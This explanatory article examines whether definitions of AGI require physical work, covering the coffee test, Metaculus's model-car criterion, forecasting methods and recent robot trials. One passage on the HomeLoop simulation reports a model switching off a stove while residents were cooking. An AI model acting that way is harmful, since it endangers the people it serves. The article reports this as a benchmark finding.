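# Physical and Embodied Task Requirements in Definitions of AGI

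## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. A chess computer that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is narrow AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had neglected the goal of building broadly capable machines. Several large AI companies now name AGI as their goal, but they disagree on how wide the range of tasks has to be. One of the oldest disagreements is whether it includes manual work.

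In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser wrote that month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AI had met some older definitions years earlier and still fell short of others. Hanna and Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term has no precise meaning and that the definitions on offer mostly suit the finances of the people trying to build AGI. Their criticism applies most strongly to vague uses of the term. If a definition is written as a test, a claim to have reached AGI can be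 shown to be wrong, although the choice of test may still be self-serving.

Anyone who forecasts the date of AGI needs a test that could show it has not arrived. Without one, no predicted date can be shown to be wrong, and two people who answer "2028" and "2045" may expect the same machines in the same years. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. Its better version asks what score the country will get in a specific report for a specific year.

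### Physical work in early accounts

An early description of a generally intelligent machine included physical work as a matter of course. *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach's 1970 magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky. Minsky predicted that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist within three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, "grease a car", play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Other researchers told Darrach that the timetable was wishful (a common reply was 15 years), but they all expected the machine. Minsky's list was a remark to a reporter, and nobody could have used it as a test, but it placed greasing a car between Shakespeare and office politics without marking it as a different kind of task.

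The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, in Mark Gubrud's paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud required AI systems to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, to reason with general knowledge, and to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include organizing and running a mine or factory, piloting an airplane, and planning a battle. The definition clearly covers physical operations, but Gubrud wrote of replacing human *brains* in these tasks. The most natural reading is that the AI has to operate machinery, such as an airplane, that industry or the military provides.

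The narrower usage came soon after. According to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists from 2001, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Mitchell attributes the shift to robots' continued difficulty handling objects. Common definitions then dropped the physical world, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. If Mitchell is right, the physical requirement was dropped because it was hard to meet, not because anyone had shown that it was irrelevant to intelligence.

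### Four choices

Every definition of AGI settles four matters, and many settle some of them by accident.

**Which tasks count.** A definition can cover everything people do with their minds, everything they do for pay, or a short list of selected tasks. Pay provides a measure, but Morris and colleagues observe that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence have no well-defined economic value. It is easier to judge a system against a short list, but the system might pass every item and still be incapable of most other things.

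**Whether a body is required, supplied or ignored.** If a definition requires a body, the developer has to produce a working robot, and a weak gripper or a flat battery counts as a failure of the AI. If the tester supplies the body, as with Gubrud's airplane, the AI only has to control it. A definition that ignores the body contains no physical tasks. A phrase like "any task a human can do" doesn't specify which of these its author meant.

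**How well, compared with whom, and at what cost.** Most adults cannot audit a company or plaster a wall, so "as well as a human" is a much lower bar if the human is a random adult than if the human does the job for a living. A definition may also require machines to be cheaper than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey of researchers, used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". If a robot carries boxes perfectly well for $300 an hour and a porter does it for $20, the robot passes a test of ability but fails the survey's definition. Morris and colleagues think a demonstration of ability should be enough, without deployment, since laws or customs could keep a capable system out of use for years.

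A definition of AGI has to specify how to combine results across tasks. It can require a system to pass every task, pass most tasks, or reach a certain average score. Suppose a system scores 100 on each of eight desk tasks and 0 on each of two manual tasks. It fails if the definition requires every task but passes if the definition requires only most of them. Its average is 80, so it passes if the required average is 75 but fails if it is 90. Weighting the tasks can reverse the result. If the two manual tasks take up 60% of all working hours and the average is weighted by hours, the system's average drops to 40, and it no longer meets the 75 requirement.

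The combination rule can change a forecast by decades. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans then did for pay. The median answers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of those tasks within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. These figures do not identify the tasks expected to take longer, so they do not show whether those tasks are manual labour.

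Wording can also change the forecast date, even when two definitions require nearly the same capabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked one question about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and another about machines that could do the same for any occupation. Respondents put the occupation date much later, with a 50% chance only after 122 years, although an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the two dates should be close. Some of the difference between forecasts under two definitions may therefore come from phrasing rather than from whether the definitions include physical work.

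A definition also has to specify whether a single system must perform all the required tasks. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof and that the company had then used Astra to formalize and verify the result. The AGI Society objected to crediting Astra with abilities spread over several systems. The objection also matters for robots, because a company might pair a language model with separate software that moves a robot's arm.

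### One system, several verdicts

Consider a system that does an accountant's computer work as well as a good accountant, and for less money. It does other desk jobs equally well, which gives it a fair claim to generality, but it has no body and cannot carry a box across the room.

*Physical tests* require a machine to act on objects in the world. Examples are the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and the requirement in one Metaculus question that the system be able to assemble a complex model car. The accounting system fails these tests, and getting better at desk work would not help it pass.

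*Definitions by jobs or economic value* use paid work as the measure, as in "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. Whether a system qualifies depends on choices that the short wording leaves open. If manual labour counts and the system must do every job, being unable to do one physical task, such as moving a box, disqualifies it. If it must do only most of the work, the result depends on how much of the total is manual and whether one measures that total in wages, hours or number of occupations.

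*Remote-work and cognitive-only definitions* leave out physical skill. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from a group that evaluates AI models, uses the term for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects lasting months. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* likewise grades performance on non-physical tasks. The box is irrelevant under both definitions. The system could fall short only by doing some of the non-physical work badly, for instance by losing track of a project in its third month.

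Definitions that exclude physical work still have to specify whether they exclude whole jobs or only the physical tasks within them. An accountant who audits a warehouse, for example, may have to go there to look at the stock. A definition that counts only jobs a person can do entirely through a computer excludes that accountant's whole job, while one that counts non-physical tasks excludes only the visit.

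Under Gubrud's definition, by contrast, the system's lack of arms would not obviously count against it if it could move the box by controlling a forklift electronically.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

Most published predictions of when AGI will arrive come from individual forecasters, forecasting platforms and expert surveys. A forecasting platform is a website where people assign probabilities to future events and receive scores once the outcome is known. On Metaculus, a forecaster answers a yes-or-no question with a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, and a question about a date by spreading probability over a range of possible dates. The site combines everyone's forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. Unlike traders in a prediction market, forecasters on the site don't buy or sell anything.

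Each question comes with resolution criteria, the written rules for judging when and how it has been answered. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Only its administrators can resolve a question, and they follow the written text wherever possible, because two forecasters who read it differently are in effect forecasting different events, and one will get a bad score through no fault of their own. If the facts remain too unclear, administrators resolve the question as "Ambiguous" and nobody gets a score. If the criteria for an AGI question include a physical task, they are not met until a machine can do that task, even if a chief executive announces that AGI has arrived.

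In an expert survey, researchers send a definition they have written to a chosen group and pool the replies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 responded. It turns each respondent's answers into a curve showing the probability of arrival by each future year, then averages the curves. The group's 50% date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. The respondents know the field, but nobody rules on what the definition means or scores their forecasts later. The average can therefore combine forecasts from respondents who picture robots when they read "every task" with forecasts from those who picture software.

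Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that forecasts differed significantly with the conference people were attending, and that those at a meeting devoted to human-level AI expected earlier dates. Forecasts can also change quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour became 48 years earlier. Both surveys predate today's systems by several years, so they are better evidence of how experts respond to definitions than of when AGI will come.

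The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For a group, it often means the middle of the members' answers. If five people answer 2029, 2031, 2034, 2045 and 2090, the median is 2034, but the average is nearly 2046 because the one late answer raises it. If the last answer were 2300 instead of 2090, the median would still be 2034.

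The interquartile range is the span between the dates by which a forecaster gives AGI a 25% and a 75% chance of arriving. Someone who puts 25% on AGI by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 75% by 2050 has a median of 2035 and an interquartile range of 2030 to 2050. The range extends further after the median than before it, as one would expect when an event cannot happen in the past but could take a very long time. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI never arrives has no 75% date.

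## The coffee test and other household trials

The best-known physical test of AGI is the coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's home. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak gave this as an example of something robots would never manage, and other people turned it into a test. Scientific American notes that people often attribute the test itself to Wozniak.

### From a prediction to a test

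In 2007 Wozniak told the Brazilian magazine IDG Now that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes the interview at length. Wozniak said that making coffee draws on 10 or 20 years of a person's life and that a robot would need the same education. It would have to get to the house, open the door, go the wrong way, turn back, find the kitchen and detect something that might be a coffee machine. He thought nobody could program such things and that a machine would have to learn them, partly by watching people.

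The blogger rejected that last step. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, did the learning and improved the program, without the computer spending a lifetime learning the game. The blogger expected the same approach to work for any task that people fully understand. If engineers can program a robot to make coffee as they programmed Deep Blue to play chess, a robot that passes the coffee test may be no more general than Deep Blue.

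Two months later, Vizard (2007) reported in *Apple Co-Founder Looks to Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* that robotics was one of the technologies that most interested Wozniak. Assembly Magazine reported that Wozniak later challenged inventors to build a robot that could make perfect coffee in his home.

A few years after the interview, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organized a meeting at the University of Tennessee to start a roadmap for AGI. Participants looked for tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded narrow program could not. One of them proposed a formal version of the coffee test, the "Wozniak Test", and set out its rules in *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a post for the nonprofit Foresight Institute. Adams, Arel and colleagues, including Goertzel, published the results of the roadmap discussions in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial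 General Intelligence* (2012).

### What the robot has to do

The Foresight version begins outside the front door of an ordinary house or apartment. The robot must ring or knock, explain itself to the householder and wait to be invited in. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots, so the robot must hold a conversation with a stranger before it can start making coffee.

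Inside the house, the robot has to find the kitchen without a map, and then find the coffee, the water, a cup and whatever the household uses for brewing. Most of these will be behind cupboard doors. The robot may ask questions, and sometimes has to, because the coffee must suit the householder's taste. If the householder points and says the coffee is "in that cabinet over there", the robot has to work out which cabinet.

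The coffee maker could be almost any kind. A capsule machine has a lid and a button, while a stovetop pot has pieces that must fit together tightly before it goes on the heat. The robot has to work out a mechanism it may never have handled, pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup, and carry the full cup to another room. Nobody may physically assist it, so it also has to deal with its own errors. Opening the wrong cupboard only wastes time, but putting the cup in the wrong place under the spout can ruin the attempt.

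The proposal's author argues that this is a test of *general* intelligence because the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that learns, and such a robot could learn similar chores too. The author concedes that engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but points out that building a coffeemaker into the robot would be much cheaper. The author guesses that a 10-year-old would need about a week of demonstrations and practice in various homes to be able to make coffee in the vast majority of others.

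The argument from cost was stronger when the alternative to general learning was hand-coding. Companies now train robots on recorded demonstrations, and a company determined to pass the coffee test could record coffee making in a thousand kitchens. Its robot would have learned the task, as Wozniak said it must, without being able to do anything else. Robots trained on demonstrations have already completed tasks from another household test. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, the test's designer says he expected tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter to need a sense of force. Robots did them with cameras alone, after people had steered them through each task hundreds of times.

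### What each wording leaves open

Most people encounter a shorter version of the test. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* puts the machine in "an average American home", where it must find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, add water, and brew by "pushing the proper buttons". This version omits the conversation and the second room, and assumes the coffee machine has buttons.

Two later versions of the test are stricter. *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing...* is a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, about whether a robot will pass before 2029. Its rules give the robot 20 minutes in an unfamiliar home and require a published report of what it did. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), an investor's column, requires the robot to make coffee in three unfamiliar places "without making any mistakes".

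Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, extends Wozniak's coffee test by proposing that an AI should be able to work as a competent cook in any kitchen.

| Version | Where | Successes needed | Human help | Time limit | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | A typical home whose occupant has no link to the team | One cup, to the occupant's taste | Answers to questions, but no physical help | None | Not stated |
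| Wikipedia | An average American home | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Manifold | An unfamiliar home | One cup | Robot must find its own way around; otherwise unclear | 20 minutes | Public report, plus coverage in a journal or the media |
| Gunz | Three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home | Three cups, no mistakes | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Marcus's cook | Any kitchen | Competence at the job | Not stated | None | Not stated |

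The number of successes a test requires matters most. If a robot succeeds in 12% of attempts and its makers try 20 homes, they have a 92% chance of at least one success, which they can publish as the best result. The chance that the same robot succeeds in three homes in a row is about 0.2%. A robot needs a success rate of about 79% to have an even chance of three in a row, and about 97% to have a 90% chance. These figures treat the attempts as independent, though in practice some kitchens are harder than others. It also matters who picks the home. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* refers to making coffee in any randomly chosen home, which would stop developers from picking an easy one.

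"Without making any mistakes" could mean two different things. If a robot reaches for a mug, misses and picks it up on the second try, a strict judge would fail it, even though people sometimes miss too, while a lenient judge would consider only the finished coffee. The three places need only be as complex as an ordinary home, so a mock apartment in a laboratory might qualify.

Manifold's rules are longer but still ambiguous. They require the robot to adjust to variations in equipment but don't require a second kitchen, and making one cup in one kitchen would hardly demonstrate that ability. They list filters, grinders and kettles after "such as", so it is unclear whether these are examples or requirements, and a home with a capsule machine may have none of them.

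Capsule machines make the test much easier. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes an autonomous robot that served coffee in a public space for hours at a time. It turned on a capsule machine, opened the lid, inserted the capsule, placed a cup, pressed the button and delivered the drink. This refutes Wozniak's 2007 statement if the statement is taken literally, but the robot never had to search for anything because the researchers had built dispensers that held the capsules and cups where it could grasp them. In a home with a capsule machine and a full water tank, a robot could pass most versions of the test without pouring any liquid.

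The rules do not clearly exclude teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. The Foresight rules forbid *physical* assistance, but a remote operator never touches anything in the house. Manifold's rules use the word "autonomously" for moving around the home but not for handling the kettle. Their introduction refers to autonomous robots, so a judge would probably reject a cup made by a remote operator. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that 1X sells its NEO home robot with remote supervision by a company expert for chores it cannot yet do alone, and cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that the robot needs a remote operator for most tasks.

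A time limit can decide the result too. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. If a person needs 4 minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, a robot at those speeds would need 12 to 40 minutes, so some robots would meet Manifold's 20-minute limit and others would fail despite making equally good coffee. Rivière and Denain doubt that speed matters much in homes, since a slow robot still saves its owner's time.

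The requirement for published proof has inspired a parody. In Manifold's *Will a human be created that is capable of passing...*, traders bet on whether a person will pass before 2040. In April 2025 it stood at 73%, compared with 91% for the equivalent market on robots. Almost any adult could pass, but hardly anyone has a reason to document it. A robot that made coffee at home every day would also not count until someone published proof.

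### What robots have done so far

No robot is known to have passed the full test. Robots have done many of its parts, but identifying which ones takes care because companies publish far more videos than measurements. A video shows that a robot did something at least once, in conditions its maker chose, but not how many attempts it took. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, for example, presents what the company believed was the longest and most complex task a humanoid robot had completed autonomously. Rivière and Denain credit Figure with the most complete dishwasher demonstration they found, in which its robot loaded and unloaded dishes, added detergent and started the wash. The robot did not handle small cutlery, and Figure had not shown it working in a new kitchen.

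**Entering and finding the way.** The best measurements come from Apple's *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026), which tested HALO, a system that controls a humanoid robot using its own cameras and onboard computers, in six real home environments it had never seen. The robot made 10 attempts at each of six skills in each environment, 360 in all, and succeeded in 91%. It walked to a named object in 92% of attempts and stepped sideways through a half-open door in 93%. The other skills were sitting on a chair, crouching and crawling under furniture, and pushing a box at least 30 centimetres.

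HALO trained in a thousand computer-generated rooms. When Hu and colleagues varied the number of rooms, success at sitting down in new simulated homes rose from 43% with one training room to 81% with a hundred and 84% with a thousand. Practice in varied rooms evidently helps a robot cope with an unfamiliar one, which is encouraging for finding the kitchen, the part of the coffee test that Wozniak dwelt on. But none of HALO's six skills involves grasping anything, so a robot with only these skills could reach the kitchen if the doors were ajar but could not make the coffee.

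**Finding and handling objects.** Figure's later model, Helix 2.5, was tested in the largest published trial of a humanoid handling things in strangers' homes. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced on 17 September that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and posted four hours of video. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Robots whose model had the same task training but no pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9%.

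According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report on Figure's write-up, a tidying trial counted only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys. Figure gave no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person meant failure. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were all new to the robot, but Figure had trained the model on each of the three chores using data from other places. The trial shows that a robot can do a chore it was trained on in an unfamiliar home. Someone entering the coffee test could train a robot to make coffee in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the trial provides little evidence about whether a robot could work out an unfamiliar chore by itself.

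*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that Figure ran this evaluation itself. Even if the numbers are exactly right, they leave a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable housework, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A robot that made coffee as reliably as Figure's robots did these chores would succeed in three homes in a row about 18% of the time.

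In April, Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reported that Stanford's AI Index found robots failing roughly 88% of household tasks. The difference between that 12% success rate and Figure's 56% five months later does not show that robots improved that much, because Figure chose three chores and trained for them, while a broader set of tasks would include many that no one had trained a given robot to do.

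ELLMER, a system from the University of Edinburgh, is the closest match to the kitchen part of the coffee test. *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks* (Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system connects the language model GPT-4 to a robot that has vision and force sensing. The language model uses a store of relevant examples to write a plan, and the robot adjusts its actions as conditions change. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) describes how the robot takes a spoken instruction, searches the kitchen for a mug, and works out how to open drawers with mechanisms it has never encountered. It then mixes a measured amount of coffee from a jar with water from a kettle, and can adapt if somebody moves the mug.

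That covers much of the kitchen work, including an unknown mechanism and a hot liquid. But the robot is a single arm with seven joints. It did not enter a stranger's home and find the kitchen, and it used coffee from a jar, so it did not have to operate a coffee machine. ELLMER is evidence that a robot can do these steps, but the university's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate, so we can't tell how reliably it does them.

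Unfamiliar appliances are probably the largest gap. Rivière and Denain found that robots had shown only limited interaction, such as closing a microwave, with kitchen appliances other than dishwashers. Even the robots that had tidied and folded laundry in new homes had not shown that they could adapt to new appliance controls. Researchers have begun to include coffee machines in tests. In one task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a robot positions a cup, pours in beans, operates the machine and retrieves the coffee, then loads a pastry into an air fryer and takes it out. But the cup and beans are already at the machine, so the task leaves out the search that makes a stranger's kitchen difficult.

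Robots have a mixed record on pouring. Outside ELLMER, the nearest household example in the Epoch AI review is watering plants. A humanoid programmed by the Chinese company MindOn picked up a watering can, went to the plants and poured, but some of the water landed on the leaves and floor. Rivière and Denain found no demonstration of a robot watering new types of plant or working in a new place. A robot that poured coffee like this would fail the coffee test despite completing every step.

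Suppose making coffee takes ten steps and a robot gets each one right 91% of the time, which is HALO's average. It would finish all ten in 39% of attempts. If it could detect each failure and retry once with the same odds, it would finish in 92%. Recovery can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in any single skill, but only if a second try can fix the error, which is usually not the case with spilled coffee.

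The evidence is mixed. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Figure video in which the robot failed to grasp the last object on the floor, changed its angle and tried again. It also took more than five minutes to fold four towels. HALO did worse when it had to combine skills. Hu and colleagues ran three sequences of two or three skills, with 10 real-world attempts at each, and the average success rate was 70%. The robot passed through a door and walked to an object every time, but it crouched under a table, walked to a box and pushed it in only half of its attempts. In three of the five failures, it finished crouching with its head turned away from the box and never brought the box into view. Hu and colleagues propose teaching it to turn around and search. A robot that has just opened a cupboard would need this skill to find a kettle behind its back.

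A system that does well in one kitchen may not do well in another. *HomeLoop* is a simulated test in which an AI model looks after a household through a robot and smart-home devices. *HomeLoop* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 model passed 42% of 174 combinations of home and task across ten additional homes. It would have passed 60% if it had done as well on each task as it did in the main house. Of the 11 tasks it passed in the main house, it failed 9 in at least one other home. It also made kinds of error it had never made in the main house, such as switching off the stove while a resident was cooking, which it did in seven of eight homes. The experiment tested decisions in a simulator and did not test grip or balance, but it supports requiring tests in several homes.

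### From coffee to cooking

Marcus's standard is much harder than Wozniak's, because a cook has to prepare many dishes and handle food that changes as it cooks. Rivière and Denain examined a fairly modest version, in which a robot would have to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, including the chopping and peeling, and learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. They rated cooking as "early research stage", the lowest of their five grades. They rated cleaning a kitchen one grade higher than cooking, and folding laundry and tidying a bedroom two grades higher.

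Robots had cooked meat and shrimp and made an omelet and a peanut butter sandwich. Professional chefs, one of them with two Michelin stars, used robotic arms called Zippy to cook meat, but people had peeled and cut the ingredients first. Apart from specialized kitchen machines, no robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had used its existing skills to learn new recipes from a few examples. A robot also has fewer chances to recover from mistakes when cooking, since it cannot undo overcooked pasta, and serious mistakes can be dangerous.

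The review dates from February 2026, before Figure's and Apple's trials. Neither trial included cooking, so they bear mainly on the review's broader finding that the main bottleneck was transfer, the ability to handle new places, objects and tasks without extensive retraining. Figure's trial is a substantial advance in handling new places and objects, but it did not test new tasks, which a competent cook must handle whenever the menu changes.

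### When forecasters expect a pass

Manifold's traders have become more optimistic about the one-cup version. They put the chance of a robot passing before 2029 at 56% in early November 2025 and 73% by 9 May 2026. Some were reacting to company videos. In the comments, one trader linked to a product launch and wrote that a pass seemed likely in 2026. Someone later complained that the company was collecting training data in its first customers' homes.

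In July 2025, another market, Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created...*, put 38% on 2025 to 2027, 33% on 2028 to 2030 and most of the rest on the following decade. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the median falls in early 2029. The page displays a later date, July 2030, because it gives the average instead of the median.

These numbers deserve only modest weight because the markets had between 8 and 23 traders each and their prices were not always consistent. Manifold showed a 92% chance of a pass before 2035 in January 2025 and a 91% chance of a pass before 2040 in April, although any pass before 2035 is also a pass before 2040. Manifold's market for a pass before 2030 stood at 80% that April, but three months later the distribution over years implied only about 60%.

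For the three-home version, Gunz wrote in July 2026 that the median expert prediction was 2034. The column doesn't name the survey, the experts or the survey date, so readers can't check the figure from it or judge how much the respondents knew about robots. Three faultless cups would naturally take longer to achieve than one, but the difference of about five years between this date and the Manifold traders' median can't be used to measure the effect of the stricter wording, because different people made the two forecasts at different times. All of these forecasts also predate Figure's 30-home trial and Apple's results.

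## The model-car requirement in Metaculus's AGI question

Unlike the coffee test, which nobody has the authority to judge, Metaculus's question on general AI has written rules and administrators. One of its four criteria requires physically assembling a large model of a Formula One car. Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, wrote the question, which opened in August 2020. According to Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, about 1,900 people had made forecasts by early December 2026, when the question was still open and the estimate was April 2030.

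### The four criteria

The AI has to be "a single unified software system" that can do four things, each of which at least some humans can do:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges converse with people and with the AI and try to tell which is which. The test is adversarial, meaning that the judges ask difficult questions designed to favour the humans. Participants can send images and audio as well as text.
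- It assembles a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on a set of multiple-choice exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, and only its first answer to each problem counts.

The exam criterion used to be stricter. An older copy of the rules, in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, also required at least 75% in every subject. The March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* no longer includes that condition. A system could now score 40% in one subject and 91% in the other 56 and still average just over 90%.

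"Unified" means that the system is integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to report its progress and identify objects while it builds the car. The rules exclude a system "cobbled together" from parts that each specialize in one of the tasks. It is less clear whether they exclude a system in which a language model plans the build and a separate neural network moves the arms, as in many current robots. These parts divide the work by function rather than by task, so an administrator could reasonably accept them as one system.

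### The assembly clause, phrase by phrase

The clause requires "general robotic capabilities", but a single demonstration with the car is enough to prove them. As with the coffee test, a company could pass with a robot trained only on this task, even if the robot cannot put together a bookcase. A strict administrator might object that such a robot has no general capabilities, but the company would have the better argument because the question requires only one demonstration.

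The robot must work "autonomously". This rules out teleoperation, which most versions of the coffee test don't clearly exclude. The requirement leaves unclear whether a person may open the packets, lay out the parts or hand the robot a tool.

The phrase "when equipped with appropriate actuators" means that the AI doesn't have to come with a body. An actuator is a motor, gripper or other part that lets a machine move things, and the developer can borrow or buy any that suit the job. The equipment could presumably include things that make the task easier for the AI, such as an arm that ends in a screwdriver, a tray that feeds screws one at a time, or clamps shaped to hold the chassis. But if no existing robot hand can place a screw less than 2 mm across, even a very capable AI cannot complete the demonstration.

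The phrase "human-readable instructions" excludes a computer file that specifies every part's position, unless people can read it too. The printed guides consist of numbered photographs with short captions, many of which make no sense without the photograph ("position the injector ... as shown"). The clause doesn't require these particular guides, so a developer could rewrite them as several hundred pages of exact text, which would remove much of the difficulty of interpreting pictures.

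The rules don't define "satisfactorily". A hobbyist posting as spirot (2021), in *Deaugostini ( Centauria ) Ferrari 312T4*, found that the suspension screws needed a lot of force and some heat, and still had some play afterwards. Another forum member complained of wavy bodywork and poor paint. If a careful human builder ends up with a loose suspension, a robot should be allowed one too, but the rules don't cover crooked decals, a missing cable or a scratched body. They also don't specify whether the optional parts count. The kit's last ten stages mostly add an alternative rear wing, a set of rain tyres and stands for displaying the bodywork.

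The robot may instead build "the equivalent" of this model, which is sensible because Agora Models sells its edition of the kit only to club members and limits it to 60 sets. But "equivalent" could refer to the number of parts, the variety of skills required or the length of the build. A 450-piece LEGO set would match the car only in the number of parts.

### What the build involves

Agora Models lists its *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* as having about 450 parts, in die-cast metal and plastic, and a working suspension. The finished car is 550 mm long and weighs 2.65 kg. The instructions have 112 stages, most with four to ten steps.

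The screws alone make the assembly challenging. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02*, the guide to stages 7 to 15, lists 16 types, the smallest 1.7 mm across and 3 mm long. Types J and N are both silver, round-headed and 2.3 by 5 mm. They differ only in their threads, because J cuts its own groove in plastic while N goes into a ready-threaded hole in metal. Stage 8 comes with three screws and uses two, so a robot can't detect a forgotten screw by checking for leftovers.

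The engine has 12 flexible spark plug leads, plus a short cable in the middle. The builder checks the length of each lead and trims it if necessary, widens one end with a cocktail stick to a depth of no more than 2 mm, and pushes on a cap. The builder then routes each lead in front of the air-intake trumpets and below a flange to its own pin on the cylinder head. Flexible parts are difficult for robots because they change shape when touched, so a lead may bend away from the path a robot has planned for it. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 04* adds cables up to 340 mm long, and stickers that the builder applies to the seat belts with tweezers.

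The right amount of force varies from step to step. The builder has to press the two halves of the engine together fairly hard by hand, but must not press on the mesh of the trumpets, which deforms easily. If a trumpet doesn't fit, the builder files the hole wider instead of pushing. An earlier edition of the guide, Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014), starts with decals. The builder soaks each one in warm water for about 30 seconds, slides it off its backing with tweezers, nudges it into position with a cotton bud and lets it dry for several hours. Glue doesn't stick to chrome, so the builder next scrapes and sands the chrome off where parts will join.

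The order of assembly matters, and sometimes the builder has to undo earlier work. In Centauria's fifth stage, the builder takes apart a brake assembled in the third. In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*, the builder removes the rear wing, the shock absorbers and several supports from the nearly finished car. The builder then fits a new suspension support and puts the shock absorbers back, referring to stage 75 if necessary.

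If each stage took a person 15 minutes, which is only a guess, the whole car would take 28 hours plus drying time. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, so a robot would need 84 to 280 hours. Metaculus sets no time limit, so a slow robot can pass, but it has to work for days without making an error it can't repair.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the build consists of 450 steps, one for each part. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish the car in about 1% of attempts. At 99.9%, it would finish in 64% of attempts. Since one demonstration is enough, a developer with the 99% robot and a hundred kits would have roughly a two-in-three chance of getting at least one complete car. Recovering from mistakes would improve these odds. A screwdriver can undo most mistakes, but errors with glue and decals are harder to correct.

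### Three ways to settle the question

The older copy of the rules on Manifold lists three ways the question can resolve, and it resolves by whichever comes first. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all four criteria. The system's developers can make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them. Or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. In each case, the official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities.

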